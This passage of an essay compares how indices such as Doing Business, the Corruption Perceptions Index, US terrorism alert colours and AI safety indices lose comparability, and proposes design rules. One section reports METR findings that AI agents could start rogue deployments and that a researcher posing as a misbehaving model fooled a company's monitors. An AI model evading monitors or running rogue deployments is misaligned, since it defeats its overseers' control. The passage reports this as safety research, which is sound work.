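Devarajan defended the new indicators in *Wrong Criticisms of Doing Business* (2018) by citing a 2013 review that had asked the Bank to cover more of what entrepreneurs face. The review had also recommended dropping the overall ranking. The Bank added the indicators but kept the ranking, so every new indicator fed into the number that governments watched most closely.

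Morck and Shou found a sound economic reason for every change they examined, but concluded that many sensible changes together had made the data less useful. They preferred changes that the Bank could apply to old data. When the Bank added equal treatment of women to the indicator for starting a business, it recalculated all earlier years. It did not do this when it made similar additions to the indicators for property and contracts, so scores on those two from before and after the change are not comparable.

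They also proposed a second index under a different name, built only from components that had not changed, such as the time and cost of getting a permit. The Bank's staff already had an internal version. The drawback is that this index would omit newer measures, such as the quality of courts and land registries. It would probably also have to leave out the cross-border trade indicator entirely, because the Bank had rewritten the case it asked respondents about.

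Others doubted that the ranks were precise enough to justify so much attention. A commentary by the Center for Global Development (2018) pointed out that in the World Bank's separate Worldwide Governance Indicators, the error range for a mid-ranking country such as Ecuador covers 20 to 40 places. If Doing Business was about as imprecise, even Chile's published fall of 21 places could be noise. The commentary asked the Bank to publish standard errors, which would also have helped readers judge India's jump.

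### Altered data and the end of the report

The audit covered only the 2015 to 2017 editions. In June 2020 staff reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions, and the Bank paused the report. According to Al Bawaba's *World Bank to Stop Issuing Doing Business Reports* (2021), outside investigators then looked into claims that the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had pressured staff over China's data. Georgieva rejected the findings about her own role.

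According to investigators quoted in Norvan Reports' *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report*, Simeon Djankov, who co-wrote the 2002 study behind the project, overruled the team and told it to leave three of Azerbaijan's reforms out of the 2020 edition. The Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) summarizes the affair as insiders pressuring researchers while under pressure from national governments. No rule about comparable methods would have prevented this, because the ranking had become valuable enough for governments to lobby over it, and the people they lobbied had authority over the people who compiled it.

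The World Bank (2021) ended the report on 16 September 2021. The Bank had commissioned an outside review of the method nine months earlier and published that review four days after the decision.

Business Ready, the successor to Doing Business, first appeared in October 2024. It has no overall ranking and separately scores a country's regulations, its public services and how smoothly things work in practice. It uses surveys of firms as well as experts' answers. This design responds to several old complaints, including one by Sandefur and Wadhwa that Doing Business counted the burdens of regulation and none of its benefits. Dropping the overall rank also removes the most obvious result for a government to lobby for. It is too early to tell whether scores will stay comparable. The first edition covered only 50 economies, so averages will shift as the World Bank adds more.

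### Corruption scores before and after 2012

The Corruption Perceptions Index scores countries on how corrupt experts and business people think their public sectors are. Transparency International, which campaigns against corruption, compiles it every year from other organisations' surveys and assessments.

Until 2011 the Corruption Perceptions Index ran from 0 to 10, and Transparency International converted each source's results to that scale using the source's ranking of countries. A country could therefore lose points because others had overtaken it or because a source had added countries with little corruption. The method and sources also changed from year to year. An archived encyclopedia article, *Corruption Perceptions Index*, reports that one of Transparency International's national chapters disowned the results after a new method raised its country's score and the media reported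 an improvement.

The 2012 revision fixed the reference point. According to Transparency International's *The ABCs of the CPI*, the publisher now rescales every source with the global mean and standard deviation from 2012. If $x$ is a country's value in a source, and $m$ and $s$ are that source's mean and standard deviation in the reference year, then

$$\text{score} = 45 + 20 \times \frac{x - m}{s}$$

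on a scale with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 20. Suppose a source had a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 in 2012, and gave some country 60. That country scores 55. If every country in the source later improves by ten points, this one has 70 and the mean is 60. Rescaling with the new mean would give 55 again and hide the improvement, whereas the 2012 mean gives 65.

Transparency International also changed the scale to run from 0 to 100. It explains in *Putting public sector corruption on the map* that it wanted to make the change of method obvious. A reader who sees a 4.1 followed by a 43 is unlikely to think the score has improved tenfold. Transparency International says that only scores from 2012 onwards can be compared.

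### What the fixed scale leaves open

The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Post-2012 CPI Scores Can't Be Compared Across Time, Either* (2014) disputed the comparability of the later scores two years after the revision, and a follow-up made the same argument from the 2014 data. Transparency International calls several of the objections valid. The organisations behind the sources may use different experts each year, or add and remove countries. An expert may also rate a country relative to its neighbours, so that the country's rating falls when its neighbours improve. Fixing the mean and standard deviation of the final scale doesn't correct these problems.

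The mix of sources can change too. If three sources give a country 40 and the index adds a fourth that gives it 52, the country's average rises to 43 even though nobody has changed their opinion. Rescaling makes a new source comparable for the world as a whole, but not for each country. In its guide to the 2017 index, Transparency International warned that scores from individual sources were not comparable with earlier years, because it had added a source in 2016 and changed how it filled in missing values. It still considered the combined scores comparable.

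Each country's score now comes with a standard error and a 90 percent confidence interval, and the publisher identifies which changes over time are statistically significant. In a simple version of such a test, a change between two years counts only if it exceeds

$$1.645 \times \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$$

With standard errors of 2.5 points in both years, the threshold is 5.8 points. A rise from 40 to 43 could then easily come from disagreement among the sources, while a rise from 40 to 48 probably does not. The formula assumes the errors in the two years are independent. If the same source scores a country too low in both years, part of the error cancels out, and a smaller change may be real.

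These figures are a reason to avoid headlines about a country's two-point gain. They do less to address the critics' main worry, because the standard error reflects how much the sources disagree. If a well-publicised scandal makes every group of experts harsher at once, their ratings fall together and the interval stays narrow. A government might even cause such a fall by starting to prosecute corrupt officials. The 2012 revision repaired the scale, and scores since then are far safer to compare than earlier ones, but a significant change in the index is still a change in what experts think.

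### Five colours for terrorism

In March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks, the United States introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System. Its levels were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The Columbus, Georgia Office of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* explains that the colours were meant to reflect both how likely an attack was and how serious it might be, and that each level triggered particular measures by public agencies. The Transparency Policy Project lists four criteria for choosing a level: how credible, corroborated, imminent and grave a threat was. The system had no formula for combining them, so a likely small attack could get the same colour as an unlikely huge one.

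The country started at yellow. The table lists every rise after that.

| Raised | Level | Covered | Lowered | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2002 | Orange | Whole country | 24 September 2002 | 14 |
| 7 February 2003 | Orange | Whole country | 27 February 2003 | 20 |
| 17 March 2003 | Orange | Whole country | 16 April 2003 | 30 |
| 20 May 2003 | Orange | Whole country | 30 May 2003 | 10 |
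| 21 December 2003 | Orange | Whole country | 9 January 2004 | 19 |
| 1 August 2004 | Orange | Financial firms in and around New York and Washington | 10 November 2004 | 101 |
| 7 July 2005 | Orange | Mass transit | 12 August 2005 | 36 |
| 10 August 2006 | Red | Flights from the United Kingdom | 13 August 2006, to orange | 3 |
| 10 August 2006 | Orange | All other commercial flights | Never | – |

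The national threat level was orange for a total of 93 days, all before 10 January 2004. It then stayed at yellow for the next seven years, and it never went below yellow. On 8 December 2010, the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) still showed yellow for the nation and orange for all flights, more than four years after the plot that had led to the orange level for flights.

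The official reasons for the changes show that a colour could stand for different things. The government lowered the level for financial firms in 2004 after permanent protective measures were in place, so the lower level partly reflected better defences. It raised the level for mass transit after the 2005 London bombings, although it said it had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. In 2006 it set the level to red partly to match Britain's alert.

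Complaints had begun within two years. Christopher Shays, chair of a House of Representatives subcommittee, opened the hearing recorded in *Homeland Security Advisory System* by saying that the scheme seemed to be losing "both its credibility and its audience". The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* listed vague warnings, a lack of specific protective measures and the cost of each change among the scheme's problems.

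### The 2009 review

An official task force reviewed the system in 2009, and Security Debrief reproduced its findings. The task force found that the system worked reasonably well for police forces, local governments and companies, which had written plans for each colour level and so knew how to respond. Members of the public had no such plans, and the task force found indifference among them at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst.

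The task force attributed much of the trouble to the alert level rising more easily than it fell. Officials who lower the alert just before an attack will be blamed, but they risk little by leaving it high. The task force wrote that "the escalators need to run both ways" and proposed that any raised level should return to guarded after 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. It also wanted three levels instead of five, alerts for particular places and industries, advice with each alert, and an explanation afterwards of what had happened to the threat. Its members split evenly on whether to keep the colours.

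The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) contains the minutes of the meeting that received the report. Harold Schaitberger, a council member, had the impression that New York, Washington and probably most other big cities had been at "permanent orange" since 2001. The chairman, William Webster, replied that most of the country was at yellow and that orange applied to aviation. If a member of the government's own advisory council was unsure of the colour, the colour can hardly have informed many travellers.

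### Alerts that expire

In 2011 the National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colours with alerts that describe a particular threat and what people can do about it. Each alert has what Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* calls a "sunset provision", meaning that it expires on a set date unless the Secretary of Homeland Security extends it. Under the old system it took a decision to end an alert, so the change reverses the incentive that had kept flights at orange for years.

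In a Stanford thesis, *The Problem of Warning*, Grossman (2015) found that the new alert system had issued no alerts since it began, a period that includes the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. An alert that requires specific information cannot warn of an attack that nobody has detected, so the lack of an alert before the bombing does not prove that the design failed. But a lack of alerts is hard to interpret, since it could mean that there was no specific threat, that officials knew of one and kept it secret, or that they had set the threshold for an alert too high.

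The system now also has bulletins, which cover less specific threats and which officials review on a timetable. Bulletins give the public some information when there is no alert, but if officials keep renewing one, people could become as used to it as they were to yellow. Neither alerts nor bulletins set a standing national threat level, so nobody can use the system to compare the threat in two different years. The old color scale didn't allow that comparison either during the seven years it stayed at yellow.

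## What the cases share, where they differ, and which design rules follow

The table compares the main indices. Its last column lists only decisions that someone has openly tied to a score, and excludes conclusions that customers draw from a score on their own.

| Index | Construct | Scale | Who judges | What changed | Can readers link old and new readings? | Decision tied to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
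| Doomsday Clock | Nearness of man-made catastrophe | Time to midnight | One editor at first, now 18 experts | Threats covered, judges, size of steps | No | None |
| IMD AI Safety Clock | Risk of uncontrolled general AI | Minutes to midnight | IMD's team | Wording of midnight, perhaps the rule for moves | Only roughly | None |
| AI Safety Index | Responsible conduct of AI companies | F to A+ | Six to eight outside experts | Indicators, reviewers, companies | Partly, best since December 2025 | None |
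| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure by developers | 0–100 | University researchers | 91 of 100 questions, companies | From 2023 to 2024 only | None |
| Companies' own risk levels | Danger of a company's models | Named levels | The company | Definitions and required actions | Only if the company applies old rules to new models | Safeguards and release |
| SaferAI's scores | Strength of written safety frameworks | 0–100% | SaferAI's researchers | Evidence counted, after the first edition | Since July 2025 | None |
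| Concordia's Risk Index | Risk from a model in four domains | One score per domain | Benchmarks | Version 2.0 in July 2026 | Only for models rescored on the new version | None |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | General capability | Open-ended | A statistical model of benchmark results | Benchmarks | Yes, within one release | None |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | General capability | 0–100 | Weighted benchmarks | Tests, several times a year | Only for models tested on both versions | None |
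| Doing Business | Ease of business regulation | Rank among 190 countries | World Bank staff, from local experts' answers | Indicators | Neighbouring editions | Reform targets in some countries |
| Corruption Perceptions Index | Perceived public corruption | 0–100, earlier 0–10 | Outside experts and business people | Reference point in 2012, sources | From 2012, within error margins | None |
| US terrorism colours | Threat of attack | Five colours | Government officials | What a colour stood for | No | Protective measures |

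Most of the last column is empty. In the exceptions, people with a stake in the result set the score or tried to influence it. OpenAI and Anthropic rate their own models, American officials chose the colour that their own agencies then had to act on, and governments lobbied the World Bank to improve their rankings. The university team behind the transparency index has much less to gain from any particular result, but publishing the index doesn't trigger any automatic action.

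Whether readers can link two readings depends mostly on which evidence survives. Anyone can run a new test on an old model if its weights are public, and researchers can reread the reports that companies wrote in 2024, but the editor who set the Doomsday Clock in 1953 is no longer alive to judge today's world.

### Four ways for a score to lose its meaning

Widening scope is clearest in the Doomsday Clock, which began with nuclear war and now also covers climate change, biology, AI and autocracy. Scope can also shrink. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk categories, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition covered. The report discloses this change in its opening pages, and it publishes no score that readers could mistakenly compare across editions. The Corruption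 Perceptions Index has kept the same scope because it has always measured perceived corruption in the public sector. The scope of IMD's clock has also stayed largely the same, but only because it covered too much from the start.

Changed indicators did the most damage to the transparency index and to Doing Business, where reasonable revisions account for about 16 of the places Chile lost. The two clocks have no list of indicators to change, but their judges can still consider different things each year, and no methodology page will record the change.

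A label is redefined when the word stays the same but its definition or consequences change, as happened to Anthropic's ASL-3, OpenAI's "high" and IMD's midnight. A score that counts satisfied questions can hardly be redefined this way, because 58 out of 100 has no separate definition to rewrite. Letter grades fall in between. A 3.0 still earns a B in the AI Safety Index, but the reviewers' view of what testing deserves a B may have changed.

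Saturation mainly affects indices built on benchmarks, such as Concordia's. Epoch AI avoids it by linking harder tests to older ones, but this makes the scores for the newest models uncertain. Scores in company indices are still well below the maximum. The best grade in the AI Safety Index is a C+, and the highest score SaferAI has given is 34 percent, although a few individual questions have saturated.

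These problems need different repairs. Back-scoring shows how much a new list of questions changed the scores, but it doesn't help with a test that every model passes. Harder questions can help there, but they won't restore a promise that a company has removed from its definition of a risk level.

### The dispute over aggregation

Some statisticians would publish a good set of indicators without combining them into a composite score, because they consider the weights arbitrary. A description quoted in the OECD handbook calls them "non-aggregators". "Aggregators" believe that a summary can capture something real and that a bottom line attracts the attention of the media and, through them, policymakers. The handbook does not resolve the disagreement.

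*Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2011) makes the best-known case against composite indices. Martin Ravallion, who directed the World Bank's research group on development, uses "mashup index" for a composite whose producer can choose any variables and weights the available data allow. Gross domestic product is also a composite, but its weights are market prices, and economic theory explains when those prices are suitable. Nothing comparable constrains a mashup's weights, and its producers rarely tell readers what trade-offs they have built in.

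Ravallion's most striking example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. In 2010 its producers switched from adding these components to multiplying them. This unintentionally made an extra year of life expectancy worth about 50 cents of annual income per person in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Because Zimbabwe's income score was very low, gains in the other components added little to its total, and it would have needed a life expectancy of over 150 years to match the next-lowest country.

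AI indices could have the same problem if they multiply scores to stop strong ones from hiding a dangerous weakness. In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, six of the nine companies got an F for Existential Safety. If the Future of Life Institute multiplied its domain scores and counted an F as zero, all six would score 0 overall, whatever they did about testing, governance or anything else.

Ravallion isn't reassured by high correlations between versions of an index either. The World Bank distributes aid using a composite of its staff's ratings, with extra weight on governance. The weighted and unweighted versions have a correlation of 0.96, but aid rises so steeply with the score that switching to the weighted version would change the allocation by at least 20 percent for 31 of 77 countries. If an AI regulator attached a rule to a cut-off score, two nearly identical rankings could likewise put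 different companies on the wrong side of the cut-off.

The OECD handbook makes a more modest case for composites. It argues that they are easier to interpret than a long list of indicators and that they put performance at the centre of policy debate, and it recommends using them to start a discussion. It compares them to mathematical models, which depend more on craftsmanship than on universal rules, and says their justification lies in fitness for purpose and acceptance by peers.

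*Of apples and oranges* (Saltelli, 2006), a talk by a statistician at the Joint Research Centre, also treats purpose as central. Academics build some indices to uncover a hidden pattern for an audience of other academics, while campaigners build others to get headlines. Saltelli counts advocacy among the benefits, citing the economist Amartya Sen, who first opposed composite indices but came to accept them when the Human Development Index put Sen's theory of human capabilities into practice. Ravallion disputes that the index owes much to the theory, because the index includes national income, which Sen had questioned as a measure of welfare.

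Kuc-Czarnecka, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2020), in *Quantitative Storytelling in the Making of a Composite Indicator*, reply directly to Ravallion that using prices as weights is also a value judgement, because it assumes that money can represent social and ecological outcomes. In their view, every index tells a story, and problems arise when its producer claims to be neutral. They want producers to declare what they stand for. The Future of Life Institute does this fairly well by saying that its index is meant to create "reputational pressure". The Bulletin does it less well when it presents the clock as a metaphor to critics and as an indicator to everyone else.

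The same reply contains a technical point that helps the other side. Readers assume that an indicator with half the weight determines half the result. If the indicators are standardised and uncorrelated, however, the share of the variation in scores that comes from indicator $i$ is

$$\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

If an index gives three uncorrelated, equally variable indicators weights of ½, ¼ and ¼, the first accounts for two thirds of the variance in scores between subjects. Real indicators are correlated and some vary more than others, which distorts the effective weights further. *Weights as Importance in Composite Indicators* (Saltelli, 2011) reports important gaps between stated and effective weights in most composites.

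The AI Safety Index gives each domain a weight of 16.7 percent, but the domains don't influence the totals equally. When the July 2026 letter grades are converted to grade points, Existential Safety accounts for about 11 percent of the variance in the nine totals and Governance & Accountability for about 20 percent. Existential Safety, which the institute calls the industry's weakest domain, has the least influence on which company comes first because nearly all of them do badly on it.

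The cases support Ravallion's view that composites are poor guides to decisions. A customer can't act on the fall in OpenAI's score from 2.31 to 2.28, but can act on its six domain grades. The cases also support the defenders' view that composites attract attention, because companies began answering a safety survey whose only purpose was to feed a grade. They give the least support to the OECD's claim that composites can assess progress over time, since the composite is usually the worst number to use for that.

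Ravallion's preferred way to set weights would be hard to use for AI. He suggests modelling how each component affects the outcome people care about, such as investment in the case of business regulation. There are data on stolen accounts and successful jailbreaks but none on AI catastrophes, so the weight of existential safety will remain a value judgement. Estimating weights from the indicators themselves, as Epoch AI does with benchmarks, makes sense only if they all reflect the same underlying thing. That is roughly true of capability tests, but not of a whistleblowing policy and a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

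### Dashboards, forecasts and written assessments

A dashboard shows the indicators without adding them up. *Composite indices* (Heys, 2024) calls the choice between a dashboard and a single number an age-old debate in statistics. According to the UN Statistics Division, a dashboard imposes no judgement about which series matter most, but it can leave trade-offs unclear and grow too large for policymakers to digest. In an example from a Joint Research Centre brief on wellbeing (JRC), one person has an income of 50,000 and a health score of 70, while another has an income of 40,000 and a health score of 100. Nobody can say who is better off without deciding how much health matters.

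Publishers often don't need to choose weights to rank companies. In July 2026, Anthropic's letters in the AI Safety Index were at least as high as OpenAI's in all six domains, OpenAI's were at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's were at least as high as Meta's. No set of weights on those letters could reverse that order. Further down, xAI scored higher than Alibaba Cloud on risk assessment and safety frameworks but lower on current harms and governance, so their order depends on the weights. A publisher could report the comparisons that hold under any weights and say that the others depend on the reader's priorities.

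Dashboards also suit people who have to act on the results. Ravallion imagines a government choosing between cash payments and better services for each district. A combined poverty index can be the same for a district that lacks income and one that lacks clinics, so the government needs the separate figures. But a dashboard doesn't keep scores comparable when its items change. The transparency index's capabilities score would have fallen on a dashboard too, because the questions changed. *On dashboards and indicators with TP2* adds that if a dashboard's designers have no theory of what the domains are for, anyone who later wants a total has to set the weights by convention.

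Probability forecasts are easier to check, provided they concern a defined event by a set date, because anyone can score them afterwards. The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so if the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 20 percent scores 0.04 and one of 60 percent scores 0.36 (lower is better). The estimates on IMD's web page often lack a defined event or a set date. The page lists Elon Musk's estimate of 20–30 percent for an "existential AI catastrophe" and Dario Amodei's of 10–15 percent for a civilisational one, with no date for either.

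Unlike a reading of "18 minutes to midnight", a forecast can also be used in a calculation. If a safeguard would cut the chance of a $50 million incident next year from 10 to 4 percent, it is worth up to $3 million to a company that cares only about the average loss.

Forecasts have their own problem with time, though. If the risk is the same every year and amounts to 10 percent over 30 years, then after ten uneventful years the chance of the event by the original deadline is

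$$1 - 0.9^{20/30} \approx 6.8\%$$

Anyone comparing the two figures would think the danger had fallen by a third, when only the window had shrunk. Using a rolling period, such as "within the next five years", avoids this. Forecasts of extinction have a further weakness, because if it happened, nobody would be left to score forecasters who had put its probability too low. It is better to ask about earlier and more frequent events, such as confirmed thefts of a leading model's weights. Bengio and colleagues drew on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to add more specific scenarios and forecasts to their 2026 edition, which otherwise assesses the evidence in words.

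METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report also uses words rather than a score. It found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. A safety manager can use this assessment because it distinguishes between agents' ability to start a rogue deployment, hide it and keep it running.

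The evidence is just as specific. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attempt. A single grade for monitoring would have had to average these two results.

METR says it could repeat the assessment periodically. If the next edition found that agents could hide a large deployment, readers would know that something important had changed, even without a rating scale. But "plausibly" and "significant scale" are also labels, and their meaning can drift as ASL-3's did. The comparison would also fail if a company gave METR less access. Written assessments take longer to read than a score, and they don't help a journalist rank nine companies.

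### Nine design rules

The publisher of a composite should first define in writing what it measures, precisely enough to exclude something. IMD's accounts of midnight range from significant harm to existential risk, so almost any AI news can count. The drawback of a precise definition is that a danger may later appear that it leaves out, and the publisher will then need a separate score for it. The definition doesn't have to list AI's dangers, which nobody could do in advance. "Events that kill at least a million people" covers hazards that nobody has thought of and still excludes job losses. *Navigating uncertainty in environmental composite indicators* observes that researchers concentrate on later construction choices and give much less attention to this early stage, which covers the underlying framework and the selection of indicators.

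The publisher should then keep a core of the questions unchanged and publish a separate score for it, while remaining free to change the rest. The transparency index kept only nine questions in 2025, too few for a useful comparison. A fixed core becomes outdated over time, and because companies know which questions will return, they have an incentive to work on those and neglect the others. If companies gain on the core but do no better on new questions about the same practices, the core has probably stopped measuring the construct.

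Back-scoring at every revision takes staff time and requires a good archive, but it let auditors in the Doing Business affair check whether the new methods had singled out Chile. If the old evidence doesn't cover the new questions, which is the usual objection to back-scoring, the publisher can report a range, counting every unknown answer as no at one end and as yes at the other. Alternatively, an expert panel can re-mark a few old evidence sheets.

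An index that reports an average should also report one for a matched sample, meaning only the companies graded both times. The seven companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2025 scored slightly higher on average a year later, even though newcomers pulled the overall average down. A matched sample can't replace the full average, because it leaves out newcomers, which may be the most worrying companies. It can also make an industry look better than it is if the worst performers drop out. Listing the companies that left, with their last scores, mostly solves this problem.

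Index publishers should report weights, uncertainty and sensitivity tests in the same publication as the score, because a change in weights can change the result. Google DeepMind's C, for example, becomes a C- if Existential Safety counts twice. *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* (Seth and McGillivray, 2018) proposes agreeing on the lowest and highest acceptable weight for each component, then checking whether a country's improvement holds across all the permitted weights. This kind of reporting makes results less newsworthy, and Ravallion expects that honest uncertainty would leave many rankings inconclusive. Transparency International marks the changes that are statistically significant, which takes readers no effort to use and so addresses some people's objection that readers ignore error margins.

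After a large revision, the publisher should openly start a new version, as Transparency International did with its new scale in 2012 and Artificial Analysis does with its numbered versions. This ends the old series, so the publisher can no longer claim a record high or low. Starting a new version several times a year, as Artificial Analysis does, may also confuse readers. It would help to save changes for one revision a year and publish that year's results on both the old and new scales.

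A scale with a fixed end causes trouble if the end stands for something nobody can locate. The Bulletin's board has had to move the Doomsday Clock towards midnight in ever smaller steps. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem because it has no ceiling, but an open scale is harder to understand, since a score of 160 means nothing to a newcomer. Fixed ends are harmless in a count of published documents, where 100 percent means all of them. The clock's defenders will say that midnight makes it memorable. The Bulletin could keep the clock image to show direction and use another scale for size.

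Levels should come with named actions. OpenAI's Critical rating led to tighter security within days, whereas the colour-coded terrorism alerts meant little to the public, who had no plan to follow. But consequences also give the scorer a reason to avoid assigning a level. Both of Anthropic's clarifications of its threshold for AI research made it harder to reach. This is a strong reason not to let a company judge alone, but levels should still have consequences. An outside body can review the rating, as METR did for Anthropic, and the company can put the definition and the required action in one dated document so that it can't quietly change either.

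Finally, a publisher should retire an index that no longer informs anyone, as the American government did with its colour-coded terrorism alerts. Retirement gives up a long history of readings and a familiar name, which can be valuable to a campaign. The Doomsday Clock still reaches a huge audience, and its publisher could reasonably keep it for that reason alone, as long as it stops announcing record readings. A publisher can make the choice easier by setting a review date in advance and asking then whether anyone can name a decision that the last three readings affected.

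### The rules applied to an invented index

Suppose a research institute launches an index of "what a company does to find and limit severe harm from its own models". The index has 20 equally weighted yes/no questions. Twelve form a frozen core, and the institute may replace the other eight. Between editions, a board member proposes a question on whether companies support a licensing law. The institute rejects it because the definition covers conduct, not opinions.

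The institute replaces all eight changeable questions for edition 2. Dogwood has closed, and Elm is new. The institute back-scores the three remaining companies, but its files lack the information needed to answer two of the new questions for Alder and two for Birch.

| Company | Core, edition 1 (of 12) | Core, edition 2 (of 12) | Edition 1 as published | Edition 1 on the new list | Edition 2 | Change on the new list |
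|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 9 | 10 | 75 | 50–60 | 65 | +5 to +15 |
| Birch | 6 | 7 | 50 | 35–45 | 45 | 0 to +10 |
| Cedar | 3 | 3 | 35 | 25 | 30 | +5 |
| Dogwood | 8 | – | 60 | – | – | – |
| Elm | – | 2 | – | – | 15 | – |

The average of all companies fell from 55 to 39, but the average of the matched sample of Alder, Birch and Cedar fell only from 53 to 47. On the new list, these three companies rose by between 3 and 10 points on average, and their core scores rose from 50 to 56 percent. So the industry's average fell because a good company left, a weak one arrived and the questions became harder, while the companies that stayed probably improved a little.

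The institute then tests its weights. The core makes up 60 percent of the total, and the board agrees that anything from 40 to 70 percent would be acceptable. Across that range and all possible values of the missing answers, Alder's change is between +3 and +18 points, Cedar's between +4 and +8, and Birch's between −4 and +11. The institute reports that Alder and Cedar improved and that Birch's direction is unclear, although Birch met one more core question than before. All of this required 24 extra judgments, eight for each company.

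The institute calls the new total version 2.0 and leaves the core at version 1.0. If every company eventually meets all 12 core questions, it will publish one last edition with both the old core and a harder one, then retire the old core.

An insurer wants to offer a discount to safer companies. It requires them to meet at least eight of the 12 core questions, including an outside test of each new model. Alder qualifies in both years and Birch in neither, but Birch knows that it needs only one more question, as long as the outside test is among the eight. If the insurer had required a total score of 50 instead, Birch would have qualified in edition 1 and lost the discount in edition 2, even though it had met one more core question by then.
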